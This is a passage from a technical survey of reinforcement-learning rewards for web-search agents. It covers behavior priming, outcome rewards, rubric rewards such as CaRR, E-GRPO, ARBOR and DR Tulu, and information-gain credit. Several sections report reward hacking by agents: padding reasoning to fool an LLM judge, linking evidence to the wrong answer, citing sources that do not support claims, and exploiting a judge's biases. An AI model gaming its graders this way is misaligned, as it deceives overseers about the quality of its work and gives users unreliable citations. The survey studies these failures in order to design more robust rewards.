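The most surprising comparison is in the last two rows, where a model that had imitated only failed attempts ended up level with one that had imitated only successful ones. Jin and colleagues infer that the reasoning in the examples matters more than whether it led to the right answer. This makes some sense, because a failed attempt can contain six sensible turns and one bad guess, and RL then corrects the guessing.

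But much of the benefit comes from imitating Gemini at all. Imitating randomly chosen attempts raised the final score by 4.5 points, and selecting for the four behaviours added another 3.9. Selecting for the behaviours beat selecting for correct answers by 2.3 points, though that lead is fragile. On WebWalkerQA the two methods scored 37.2 and 36.8, and the model that had imitated only failures scored 35.5. Its advantage comes mainly from GAIA, where it got 28 of 103 questions right and the model that had imitated correct answers got 18. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

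Length is another possible explanation. The primed models imitated attempts that were much longer than the correct ones, and they learned to take more turns. Priming may have partly taught persistence, which would help on web tasks regardless of how the agent reasoned.

The main result reported in Behavior Priming is a relative gain of 37.2% over direct RL on the web benchmarks. This is close to the 35% gain for the second model, Llama 3.2 3B, which rose from 14.3 to 19.3, but Qwen gained about 60%, rising from 13.9 to 22.3. On seven simpler question sets, mostly those used for Search-R1, the reported gain was only 6.2%. Gemini rarely needed error recovery on such questions, showing it in 4.3% of attempts.

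Jin and colleagues attribute the effect to exploration. During fine-tuning, the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in eight attempts rose along with the behaviours. During RL, the primed model kept varying its outputs, whereas the unprimed one soon settled into a narrow routine and stopped improving. The paper also shows two attempts at a question about enrolment in a clinical trial on acne. The unprimed model repeats its first query and answers 100, while the primed model searches four times and correctly answers 90. But the primed model's transcript contains unrelated sentences about an article by someone called Greetham and about government records of aquatic species. The same sentences appear earlier in the paper as examples of the behaviours. Either someone pasted them in as illustrations or the model was reciting them, so the transcript is not good evidence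 that the model was reasoning well.

Other work gives mixed support for imitation as a first stage. In *DeepResearch-9K* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B depended on imitation, but the best agent was a Llama 3.2 3B trained with RL alone. Zhai and colleagues found that training a model to imitate 200 expert demonstrations made its searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, it produced about 15 different sequences of queries, compared with 40 for the untrained model and 46 after RL.

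The kind of example seems to matter a great deal. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of a 4B model to solve mathematics problems with tools. One version imitated complete attempts by a real agent, and the other imitated written reasoning in which an editor had replaced some passages with tool calls. On the 2025 AIME competition, the first solved 72.9% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, and the second solved 22.2%. The comparison doesn't include the model before fine-tuning, so some of the gap may be because the edited examples made the model worse.

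### A team of agents that stopped searching

RL on answers can do worse than neglect good habits. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAgent-OPD*, trained a team in which a Leader splits up the question, Searchers look things up and write reports, and an Answerer replies from the reports. A single 4B model plays all the roles. In the full method, a teacher model scores every token the Searchers write. For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained a version whose Searchers learned only from whether the team's final answer was correct. They tracked it on 1,000 fixed questions, with these results in per cent:

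| Training step | No search at all | Gave a final answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 27.0 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 78.8 | 30.9 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 49.9 | 26.0 |
| 400 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 21.8 |
| 500 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 19.2 |

Between steps 300 and 400, the team stopped searching completely. In the final test it made no searches in 20,000 attempts, yet it still produced subtasks and reports in 99.5% of them, presumably from memory. It averaged 17.8%, compared with 28.6% before training. The Search-R1 agent that learned not to search had a useless search engine, so stopping was sensible, but this team had a good one.

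Sun and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but two details of the set-up suggest one. At step 300, half of all attempts ended without an answer and scored 0, while a team that skips searching almost always finishes. The Answerer also submitted five candidate answers during training, and the team succeeded if any of them was right, so guessing from memory would succeed more often than in testing, where only one guess is allowed. The Leader, which assigns searches, had an incentive to continue them because a tenth of its reward depended on how many turns included one. The role that writes the queries did not receive this reward.

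Such a collapse is not inevitable. Sun and colleagues also trained a simpler pair, one Searcher and one Answerer, mostly on final answers. It made 2.9 searches per question and improved from 25.1% to 36.1%. Its Searcher earned up to 0.1 for searching, which may have helped, but Search-R1's method, retrained on the same 4B model, reached 33.4% without such a bonus. The failed team's result also comes from a single run. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces similar failures in other tool-using agents to RL over-amplifying the tokens that control the format of a tool call. In that paper, alternating RL with imitation during training was a more stable fix than applying both at once.

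### What more attempts reveal

Besides counting habits, one can look for new behaviour by comparing pass@k before and after RL. The table shows this comparison for three studies, in percentage points.

| Study | Task | Change with one attempt | Change at the largest *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Mathematics, no search | +2.1 | −3.4 (*k* = 64) |
| Zhai and colleagues | Two-hop search questions | −2.8 | +4 (*k* = 64) |
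| Sun and colleagues, Searcher and Answerer | Seven search question sets | +11.0 | +12.0 (*k* = 4) |

Verma titles his result "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", and the mathematics row fits the pattern of eliciting because the lead vanishes with more attempts. The drop at *k* = 64, from 66.7% to 63.3%, amounts to one problem out of thirty, so it is weak evidence of lost breadth.

The results for search agents suggest the opposite, but each has a problem. After RL, Zhai and colleagues' agent was slightly worse at answering correctly on one attempt, which is what RL was training it to do. They describe this as trading reliability for breadth, but it could equally be the result of a training run that didn't work very well and a few lucky questions. Sun and colleagues' trained pair solved 36.1% of questions on one attempt, more than the 34.0% the untrained pair solved in four. But four attempts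 are too few to show the limit of what a model can solve, and the untrained model solved 39.3% in four attempts when it was arranged as a full team with a Leader, so a low pass@k for a starting model can mean that its prompt is poor.

The largest study of this kind on search is *KARL*, by researchers at Databricks. They sorted synthetic training questions by how GLM 4.5 Air did on 16 attempts, then repeated the test after RL. Of the questions the model had failed every time, 37.2% now had at least one success, even though those questions were excluded from training. The researchers take this as direct evidence of new capability, but they did not give the untrained model another 16 attempts as a control. It would also have solved some of the questions it had failed, including more than half of those with a true success rate of 5% per attempt.

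*KARL* provides better evidence on habits, and its results contrast with those of the 1.7B model. RL on outcomes led the agent to retrieve 37% more distinct documents over the same number of searches on BrowseComp-Plus. It also reduced unnecessary searching. On questions where every version of the model found all the necessary documents, the untrained model then made an average of 134 more searches in attempts that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 56.5 after two rounds of RL. These extra searches hurt the score by using up the context and the limit of 200 turns, so the reward gave the agent an incentive to avoid them.

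The most informative experiment in *KARL* tests searching and remembering separately. The agent periodically compresses its history into a summary, and in this experiment one model searches while another writes the summaries. With the untrained model in both roles, the score on BrowseComp-Plus was 0.44. Using the trained model only to search raised it to 0.46, using it only to summarise raised it to 0.54, and using it for both raised it to 0.57. The outcome reward mostly taught this agent to retain what it had found.

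### The argument that RL only elicits

Many designers conclude from results like Behavior Priming that RL can bring out good habits but cannot create them.

1. RL can reinforce only what the model produces during training.
2. Small or ordinary models seldom cross-check sources or recover from a failed plan.
3. RL therefore makes existing strategies more frequent, and with enough attempts the starting model could solve whatever the trained one solves.
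4. New habits must come from elsewhere, such as a better starting model or examples to imitate.

*EchoSpec* (2026) relies on the claim about reinforcement when it gives its agents examples of verification before RL. Read literally, the claim excludes very little, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. In practice, it matters whether a behaviour appears and succeeds within the training budget, as in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles. The starting model doesn't fix this, because the policy changes during training and can later produce behaviours it almost never produced at the start. Easier questions also help. Yu and colleagues' 7B model made little progress on their full set of problems, where its average reward stayed near zero, but improved once they matched the difficulty to its ability.

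Jin and colleagues' own counts cast doubt on the claim that good habits are rare. Before any training, their 1.7B model verified information in 28% of attempts and recovered from errors in 40%. An average group of eight attempts would have contained about two with verification and three with recovery, so RL had plenty of examples to reinforce. The experiment shows that the answer reward failed to reinforce them, probably because these habits did not raise this model's success rate. It can't show that RL is unable to discover a habit, since the habits were already there. A weak model may compare two sources and still pick the wrong one. If so, imitation helped by making the model better at these habits as well as more likely to use them.

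On long tasks, unlike short ones, making existing behaviors more frequent can let an agent succeed where the starting model almost never would. As an invented example, suppose a search needs 20 good decisions in a row, and the starting model gets each right 60% of the time. It completes the search about once in 27,000 attempts, and has a 0.2% chance of completing it at least once in 64 attempts. If RL raises the success rate for each decision to 90%, the agent completes the search on 12% of single attempts and almost certainly at least once in 64.

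Zhu and colleagues looked for this pattern by measuring probabilities in agents that work at a computer's command line. The untrained model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. Over a whole successful attempt, the differences compounded until the trained model gave the text about 10⁹⁹ times the probability that the untrained model did. That ratio overstates the change in behavior, because it applies to the exact wording, including the reasoning, and countless other wordings would carry out the same plan. Part of this dispute is about terminology, since Zhai and colleagues use "expansion" for what is a reweighting of old strategies. A defender of the eliciting view can accept Zhu and colleagues' calculation and still argue that the agent has learned no new kind of decision.

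Whether good habits have to come from imitation depends on what the model has already learned. In the mathematics experiments of *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on worked solutions raised pass@32, and subsequent RL lowered it slightly. RL applied directly to the same early checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The suggested reason is that the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to the questions used for RL, which left little to discover. Imitation can therefore limit what a model discovers through RL. In Jin and colleagues' experiment it seems to have helped discovery, perhaps because the examples taught a way of working and, in one version, contained no correct answers.

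RL can also increase checking where it helps the agent earn a higher reward. In *CodeMidas* (2026), coding agents went from 27.2 to 40.1 searches and file reads before their first edit over the course of RL. The number of different commands they used to verify their work afterwards rose from 2.03 to 2.53, though this varied between benchmarks. A coding agent that runs a test learns at once whether its edit is wrong and can still fix it, but a search agent that cross-checks an answer often learns only that it was right, so the check doesn't change its reward.

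This suggests changing the questions as well as the reward. *EchoSpec* builds search environments in which several passages repeat a claim and an agent has to look past them to find the article with the evidence. In some environments that article is missing, and the right response is to decline to answer after at least three searches. Even a 32B model accepted the claim 63% of the time when eight passages repeated it. In these environments, an agent that stops at the first plausible answer is usually wrong, so rewarding only the final answer gives it a reason to check.

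## CaRR and other rubric rewards: paying for evidence as well as answers

A designer who wants an agent to check its answers can add a reward for evidence instead of changing the questions. Bonuses for displaying certain behaviours did badly at this, probably because agents could earn them even when their answers were wrong. Several teams instead base the extra reward on the facts an agent establishes and the pages that support them.

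### A right answer from the last clue

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) shows two attempts at one training question, in which the agent must find who took over a certain road in the early 1970s. The clues start from a charity that raises money for three health organisations. One of them is a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse", in a former capital famous for its stone buildings. The city's buses connect to a depot with access to a major highway, and a scenic stretch of that highway beside an international river became the separate road in question.

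An agent trained only on final answers worked from the end of the chain. It identified Ontario's Highway 401 and the Thousand Islands Parkway, and read that the St. Lawrence Parks Commission took over the parkway in 1970. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul in its reasoning but never found the city, and decided to cite only the transfer of the road, which it called "the core". The answer was right, so an outcome reward would give this attempt a full score.

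The habit fails when the last clue fits many answers. Another question describes a spy, the spy's spouse and their child at length, then asks the nationality of a journalist whom the spy helped research a novel. The same agent identified none of the family, settled on the American novelist David Ignatius, and answered "American". The spy was Nadezhda Ulanovskaya, and the journalist, Godfrey Blunden, was Australian.

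### How CaRR scores the evidence

Zhang and colleagues' reward, CaRR (citation-aware rubric rewards), gives credit for the clues in between. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with a placeholder for everything the agent has to identify. The parkway question might become:

1. [Charity] raises money for three health organisations, including [hospital].
2. [Hospital] has a name that suggests "God's guesthouse".
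3. [Hospital] later occupied the site of a former religious college in [city].
4. [City] is famous for its stone buildings and was once a capital.
5. [City] has buses that connect to [depot].
6. [Depot] gives access to [highway].
7. A scenic section of [highway] became [road].
8. Oversight of [road] passed to [answer] in the early 1970s.

(This split is only an illustration, and CaRR's own statements are finer.)

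When an attempt ends, a judge model reads the final response and notes the name the agent gave for each placeholder. A statement fails if any of its names is missing. The names don't have to match the ones the question writer intended, so the method needs no answer key for the intermediate steps.

The software then collects the text the agent saw from the pages it cites, including search snippets. The judge checks whether that text fully supports each remaining statement. At most 20 cited URLs count, because otherwise an agent could increase its reward by citing every page it saw.

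The supported statements must also connect to the answer. A program starts from the answer, moves to every supported statement that mentions it, then to the other names in those statements, and so on. Statements it can't reach earn no reward. If an agent found a different hospital with a similar name and a charity that supports it, statements 1 and 2 would be true and well cited but unrelated to the highway.

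The rubric score is the share of statements that pass every check. With the split above, the shortcut attempt passes only statements 7 and 8 and scores 0.25. An agent trained with CaRR took 41 rounds instead of 21 and worked through the whole chain. It identified the University Hospitals Kingston Foundation, the Hotel-Dieu Hospital, the city of Kingston and the bus terminal on John Counter Boulevard, and cited a page for each.

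### Credit for evidence only when the answer is right

Zhang and colleagues combine the rubric score with the outcome reward:

R = (1 − α) × outcome + α × outcome × (rubric score / best rubric score in the group)

The outcome is 1 or 0, and α is 0.3. A correct answer with the group's best rubric score earns 1. A correct answer with half that score earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the parkway shortcut, with a quarter of the best score, earns 0.775. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of its rubric score.

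This reward makes the most difference on questions the agent usually gets right. If all eight attempts at a question are correct, the outcome reward alone provides no training signal. With this reward, if four of those attempts have full evidence and four have half, they receive 1 and 0.85, which GRPO normalises to advantages of +1 and −1. If instead four attempts are wrong, two are correct with full evidence and two are correct with half, the advantages are −0.99, +1.15 and +0.83. The update then still reinforces the correct answers with half the evidence, though less than those with full evidence. In a group of eight, a correct answer with half the best evidence score falls below the average reward only if at least seven attempts are correct.

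### Outcome-only training and longer searches

Zhang and colleagues trained 4B and 30B versions of Qwen3. They first trained each model to imitate 832 attempts by a stronger model, then used RL on 2,234 synthetic questions with a context of up to 64,000 tokens. They tested the agents at that length and at 128,000 tokens. The table gives the 30B model's scores in per cent, with averages across BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, xBench-DeepSearch and GAIA.

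| 30B model | BrowseComp, 64k | BrowseComp, 128k | Average, 64k | Average, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 12.2 | 20.5 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| RL on outcomes only | 16.0 | 18.9 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| RL with CaRR | 17.9 | 24.8 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

(Leading agents now score above 90% on BrowseComp, so the comparison between rows matters more than the level.)

Outcome-only RL helped a great deal at the training context length, but the gain vanished when the context was doubled. The drop from 20.5 to 18.9 on BrowseComp is only about 20 questions and could be chance, but the average over four benchmarks did not improve either. CaRR's 5.9-point lead on BrowseComp is too large to dismiss as chance.

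The number of tool calls suggests a reason. It fell at first under both rewards, because an attempt that overruns the context scores 0. It then climbed steadily with CaRR, while with the outcome reward it rose slightly before falling again. On BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents solved within 64,000 tokens, the imitation-trained model cited 3.8 pages on average, the outcome-trained model 3.5 and the CaRR-trained model 4.3. The outcome-trained model also had fewer statements that passed every check, 4.0 out of 10.1 compared with 4.5 before RL. CaRR raised this to 5.2, which is less surprising because it trained the model on that measure. Even with CaRR, about half of the statements lacked a complete chain of evidence.

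So the outcome reward discouraged checking. Under a tight context limit, each extra check risked an overrun, so the agent learned to stop early, and it still did so when the limit was larger. Zhang and colleagues did not train at 128,000 tokens, where an outcome-only agent might have had less reason to learn to stop early.

### Ways to hack the rubric

The ablations with the 4B model show how much depends on each safeguard. All of these scores use the longer context.

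| 4B model | BrowseComp | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 14.1 | 30.3 |
| RL on outcomes only | 14.7 | 28.7 |
| RL with CaRR | 17.5 | 36.6 |
| CaRR without the check for names | 16.5 | 34.3 |
| CaRR without the connection to the answer | 15.1 | 31.9 |
| CaRR with rubric credit for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 27.1 |

Without the connection check, agents learned to hack the rubric with the "different hospital" trick, finding things that satisfied individual statements but had no link to the answer. This lowered scores by almost five points on average.

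Giving wrong answers credit for their evidence was worse than giving no credit for evidence at all. As with the behaviour bonus, a wrong answer can then get a positive advantage, for example when the other attempts in its group run out of context and score 0. Zhang and colleagues report that such groups were frequent early in training. CaRR is especially vulnerable because it checks that the evidence leads to whatever answer the agent gave, so a coherent chain of evidence for a wrong answer can score well.

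The four-benchmark average also varied with the weight α, from 30.8 at 0.1 to 36.6 at 0.3 and 32.4 at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues think a larger weight distracts the model from finding the right answer. They don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so part of the peak at 0.3 may be due to chance.

The judge model can also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues checked its decisions by hand on ten attempts and found that it judged 97.7% of 128 names and 95.1% of 164 statements correctly. A single mistake in the middle of a chain can disconnect all the statements behind it from the answer. If the judge wrongly rejected statement 6 in the parkway example, statements 1 to 5 would no longer count, and the thorough attempt would get the same 0.25 as the shortcut. If errors are independent and each statement has a 95.1% chance of being judged correctly, the judge would get all eight right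 only about two thirds of the time.

The ten attempts also came from the model before RL, so they can't show how well the judge works on an agent that has spent hundreds of updates learning what the judge accepts. The spy question gives some reason for concern. One of its clues is that the spouse's cover was blown in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The CaRR-trained agent noticed that its source described an encounter with a former acquaintance instead, and wrote "but we can cite that". It got the right answer, but it treated the clue as a requirement to supply a citation, whether or not the source matched.

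### Credit for near misses

CaRR provides no training signal when every attempt is wrong, which is common on hard questions. Three months before CaRR, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced E-GRPO in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*. E-GRPO takes the opposite approach, giving partial credit only to wrong answers.

Zhao and colleagues use synthetic questions like the one about Michael P. Hein. The program that writes these questions replaces names with descriptions, so it already has a list of the names the agent should find. Most teams discard this list, but Zhao and colleagues count how many of the listed names appear in the agent's reasoning. A correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer earns 0.3 times its share of the listed names, divided by the highest share in its group. Broken or overlong attempts earn 0.

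One example question asks for the director of the 1997 film whose star won an Academy Award for *The Revenant*. An outcome reward would give 0 to an agent that identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director, even though it completed most of the steps. With partial credit, an attempt that found only DiCaprio earns 0.15 if another attempt in the group found both names.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the count was a sensible guide to quality by sampling eight attempts per question from an existing agent. Correct attempts contained more of the names than failed ones on 1,939 questions and fewer on 487.

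They first considered having a language model do the matching. In preliminary experiments, the agent learned to earn credit from this judge by padding its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases that did not contain the names. They switched to exact string matching, which takes little compute and is harder to game. They also ignore names that appear only in search results, because an agent can retrieve a name without noticing it.

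String matching has its own weakness, because an agent can write a name without having found it. In one published example of a failure, the question asks for a naval officer who led a polar expedition and won a British medal. The correct answer is Karl Weyprecht, but the agent chose his co-leader, Julius von Payer. While planning its next page visit, the agent wrote that it would look for honours "such as the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal". That medal is on the list, so the guess would count as a match. An agent could presumably earn more credit by listing candidates, although Zhao and colleagues don't report that happening.

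In the E-GRPO paper's own tests, E-GRPO beat outcome-only GRPO clearly at 7B and narrowly at 30B. The 7B agent trained on a local copy of Wikipedia averaged 64.2% over seven question sets, compared with 61.4% under GRPO. The 7B agent trained on the live web scored 9.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 6.3%. At 30B, the BrowseComp score was 12.9%, compared with 12.3%, and the gain of 0.9 points on GAIA is about one question. The E-GRPO agents also used fewer tool calls, whereas CaRR's used more, plausibly because naming the right people and places takes less searching than documenting every clue.

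Zhang and colleagues retrained E-GRPO in their own set-up and got mixed results. On BrowseComp at 64,000 tokens, their 30B E-GRPO agent scored 13.1%, below the 16.0% of outcome-only RL. Averaged over all four benchmarks at the longer context, E-GRPO beat outcome-only RL by 38.4% to 37.0% with the 30B agent and by 30.5% to 28.7% with the 4B agent, but both E-GRPO agents were far behind those trained with CaRR.

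Given these figures, it is hard to argue that wrong answers should never earn credit. Credit for wrong answers was harmful when it came from CaRR's rubric, and roughly neutral to helpful when it came from a list of true names. The difference is probably due to what the credit measures. A wrong attempt that names DiCaprio and *Titanic* is closer to the answer, while a well-cited chain to the wrong answer may not be. One could test this by putting the true names in CaRR's rubric and then letting wrong answers earn credit, but neither team did.

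### Rubrics for groups in which every attempt scores the same

*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many training groups give no signal because every attempt in the group earns the same reward. Even with token F1 as the base reward, this happened in 41% to 48% of groups. Every attempt was completely wrong in about 14% of all groups and perfect in 24% to 30%.

ARBOR addresses this with general rubrics for good searching that apply to any question. It builds them from groups in which the attempts did differ. A language model compares the best attempt with the worst and with the runner-up, then drafts rubrics about how the agent searched, without judging the facts in its answer. ARBOR keeps a draft only if it gives those attempts different scores and doesn't tend to score attempts with lower F1 higher. Once eight drafts have accumulated, the language model merges similar ones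 into general rubrics. ARBOR keeps at most six of these and drops any that stop distinguishing between attempts or start giving worse answers higher scores.

The most used rubric, applied to 101 groups, rewards an agent for finding the standard name of its target before searching for facts about it. In the perfume question, the agent would first establish that the singer is Britney Spears, then use her name to search for her birthplace. Another common rubric concerns stopping once the evidence is sufficient.

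ARBOR keeps two rubrics active at a time. For each, a judge model compares pairs of attempts and picks the better one. ARBOR converts the wins and losses into a score, subtracts the group's mean and adds 0.1 times the result to the reward. It also shrinks negative scores to a quarter of their size, to avoid punishing attempts that are merely less good. When all eight answers are wrong, GRPO's normalisation can undo this reduction, as it magnified the small behaviour bonus.

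ARBOR produced different rewards within 32% to 42% of the uniform groups, and the share was highest where every attempt was wrong. A judge that picked winners at random would also produce differences, so the final scores are better evidence that the new signal was useful. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four multi-hop sets, as scored by a judge model. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards uniform groups.

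| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Fixed rubrics for each question | ARBOR without reuse | ARBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.9 | 58.6 | 59.6 |
| 8B | 56.9 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 61.1 |
| 14B | 60.8 | 59.1 | 56.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 |

A language model wrote the fixed rubrics from the question and its reference answer, without access to any of the agent's attempts. At 14B, the agent scored four points lower with these rubrics than with none. Rubrics based on real attempts did better, and reusing them across questions helped at every model size, though some of these gaps are small enough that a second training run might change them.

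The same model, Qwen3-Plus, wrote the rubrics, judged the searches and graded the final answers, so the agents might have learned to exploit its biases as a grader. Liu and colleagues therefore regraded the answers with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. ARBOR's lead over GRPO shrank only slightly, from 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 points to 3.6, 4.0 and 1.9.

ARBOR gives wrong answers process credit, as the failed behaviour bonus did, but it worked. Its check against F1 may explain this, although the check is lenient and rejects only rubrics with a negative correlation. Comparing attempts directly may also be harder to exploit than asking whether a behaviour is present. But Liu and colleagues trained for only 60 rollout steps, which gave the agent little time to learn what the judge scores highly.

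### Reports without a single right answer

Some tasks have no single correct answer to reward. A request for a survey of recent treatments, for example, has many good responses, and a long report can be excellent in one part and false in another. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8B agent to write such reports, using rubric scores as the main reward.

A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each item on the rubric a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. The score is

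S = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

Items with negative weights describe faults. If a report earns 1, 0.5 and 0 on three items of weight 1 and fully exhibits one fault of weight −1, its score is (1.5 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.17.

How well a rubric works depends largely on who writes its items and what the writer knows. A vague or invented paragraph can easily satisfy "The response should discuss benchmarks." Writing a stricter item, such as "The response should mention benchmarks A and B," requires looking up the subject. Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed rubric in 500-step training runs and used a model with search access to assess what share of the items made specific factual claims.

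| Rubric | Items with specific claims | Score on ScholarQA | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | – | 73.4 | 48.5 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 0% | 80.6 | 46.2 |
| Written from a model's memory | 22% | 83.2 | 46.3 |
| Written after a web search | 56% | 82.8 | 48.0 |

All three raised the score on ScholarQA, which tests scientific literature reviews, the same subject as the training questions. None raised the average elsewhere. The advantage of searching first was a smaller drop on other subjects.

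### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric can't anticipate every undesirable behavior. In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation. The rubric's only item was that the response should mention the first paper to propose the method. Some responses consisted of Python code, and this behavior persisted because nothing in the rubric discouraged it.

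Their remedy is to add rubric items during training. At each step, a language model reads eight reports on the same question, along with the searches behind them, and writes new items for strengths and faults that the rubric misses. In the demonstration, the model soon added items penalizing irrelevant code, and code became rarer. Shao and colleagues say the same process can catch agents copying retrieved text word for word to get a better citation score.

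To limit the amount of grading, the software drops any added item on which all eight reports score the same, since it has no effect on GRPO's advantages, and keeps the five items with the widest spread of scores. But this means an item can discourage a fault only while some reports are still free of it. Once every report copies its sources, they all score the same on an item against copying, and the software drops it. A wide spread also doesn't make an item important, and without correct answers, items can't be tested with anything like ARBOR's F1 check.

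Adding items to the rubric improved the average score on three benchmarks by up to two points over the fixed search-based rubric, and the gap grew as training went on. The full run of 4,000 steps over 70 days raised the average on all four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. OpenAI's Deep Research, a much more expensive system, scored 64.9. DR Tulu's lead comes entirely from ScholarQA, where citations count for half of the score. OpenAI's system was slightly ahead on the other three benchmarks.

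### Citations and the judge in a long run

DR Tulu's agent also earned a separate reward for citations. A judge model checked whether each claim that needed a source had one, and whether the source supported it. Shao and colleagues turned this reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving and was slowing training. In a comparison that ran to step 1,300, the agent without it did just as well (61.2 against 60.6), which suggested that rubrics alone would preserve good citations. With longer training, however, citation quality dropped, and they turned the reward back on at step 3,350.

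A reward for citations can also lead the agent to add citations that give little support to its claims. In a printed report on a genetic variant, the agent repeatedly says that variant catalogues stress the need for further laboratory studies. It cites a page whose title mentions only a total of 90 pathogenic variants for one disease. The text of the page might support the claim, but the agent seems to have cited it because the sentence needed a source.

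The judge did not have to be a strong model. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, their starting model, to write and apply the rubrics, the agent averaged 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 using OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 was also consistent as a judge, giving averages of 37.7 and 37.5 when it graded the same set of health answers twice. A consistent judge can still be biased, and an agent can exploit a bias more easily if it is always the same.

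Some evidence suggests that this happened. An agent trained without the imitation phase earned a higher training reward than one trained with it, but did much worse on the benchmarks, which use different judges and rubrics. Shao and colleagues suspect that it learned to produce what GPT-4.1-mini tends to score highly. They also suggest that when all the reports in a group are poor, the judge's ranking ends up depending on superficial features. Within a single run, though, higher reward usually went with better benchmark scores.

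Agents may not need training on reports to write them. Zhang and colleagues trained 30B agents with RL on only short-answer questions, then tested them on DeepResearch Bench, which requires reports on expert-level topics. Outcome-only RL raised the score from 37.5 to 39.3, and CaRR raised it to 42.0. CaRR's agents had to name every intermediate finding and cite a source for it in the final response, so their training was similar to writing short reports.

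## IGPO and CARL: crediting each search by how far it raises the chance of success

Rubrics and lists of names can reward evidence, but someone has to write them, and often a judge model has to apply them. IGPO (information gain-based policy optimisation) and CARL (competence-aware reinforcement learning) need only the question and its reference answer. Both score a turn by how much it changes the estimated chance of a right answer, so a good search can earn credit even if the agent later answers wrongly. IGPO takes its estimate from the agent's own probability of producing the reference answer, while CARL trains a critic to predict success.

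### IGPO: how probable is the reference answer now?

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measures the agent's progress after every search. It takes the attempt so far and adds a stock sentence saying there is now enough information to answer, followed by the reference answer. It then records the probability the model gives each token of that answer. The agent never sees the added text.

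For an answer of *L* tokens, the estimate after turn *t* and the gain from that turn are

log p_t = (1/L) × (sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens)

gain_t = log p_t − log p_(t−1)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the tokens of "McComb, Mississippi" have a geometric mean probability of 1% before the agent searches, 5% after it reads the name Britney Spears, and 80% after it reads her birthplace. The unnecessary third search leaves the probability at 80%. The three gains in log probability are ln 5 ≈ 1.61, ln 16 ≈ 2.77 and 0. The first search earns credit even if its passage never mentions McComb, in which case a bonus based on string matching would give it nothing. Wang and colleagues use logarithms for numerical stability, but they also favour early progress, since a rise from 1% to 5% counts for more than twice as much as a rise from 50% to 100%.

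A necessary search doesn't always raise the probability immediately. If the model doesn't know where Spears was born, finding her name may not help until the next search. IGPO therefore credits each turn with its own gain, all later gains and the reward for the final answer, which is token F1 with a penalty for broken format. The later terms count in full because Wang and colleagues set the discount factor to 1.

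Before adding these terms up, they normalise the gains across all turns in the group, and normalise the final rewards separately. Normalising the gains has a side effect on the length of attempts, because when gains are positive on average, every extra turn lowers the credit of the turns before it. For example, a group might contain just two correct attempts at the perfume question, one with the two useful searches and one that adds the useless third search. The average gain is about 1.75, and normalisation subtracts it from every turn's gain. The useless search ends up with −1.72, which rightly discourages it. But the first search gets +0.86 in the short attempt and −0.86 in the long one, although it did the same thing in both.

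*A²TGPO* (2026) instead compares each gain only with gains at the same turn position for the same question, and rescales the accumulated credit so that its size doesn't depend on how many turns follow.

### What the gains added to the final score

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 instruct models with Google search, using 16 attempts per question and up to ten turns per attempt. The table gives average token F1, in per cent, on three single-search and four multi-hop test sets.

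| Reward | 3B, single-search | 3B, multi-hop | 7B, single-search | 7B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 40.5 | 26.2 | 55.6 | 49.2 |
| Information gain only | 38.5 | 31.8 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| Both (IGPO) | 53.4 | 45.6 | 60.3 | 60.2 |

Over all seven sets, IGPO scored 60.2 at 7B and 48.9 at 3B, while GRPO scored 51.9 and 32.3. The 3B model probably gained more because it more often failed every attempt at a question. When every attempt fails, GRPO provides no training signal, but the information gains still differ between attempts. Unlike the bonuses for displaying good habits, these gains reward a wrong attempt only for making the true answer more probable.

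The agents in the middle row got no reward for answering correctly, yet they beat GRPO on all four multi-hop sets at both sizes. They lost to it on all three single-search sets. This pattern makes sense if the agent learns what to search for mainly from the gains, and learns to turn what it has read into an answer from the final reward.

Wang and colleagues also take the middle row as evidence that agents can't hack the information gain, since training on a flawed reward alone would usually collapse. That seems too strong, because the absence of collapse doesn't show that hacking never happens. The estimate depends on everything the agent has written so far, including its reasoning, so an agent could raise it by writing down a lucky guess or a list of candidates before finding any evidence.

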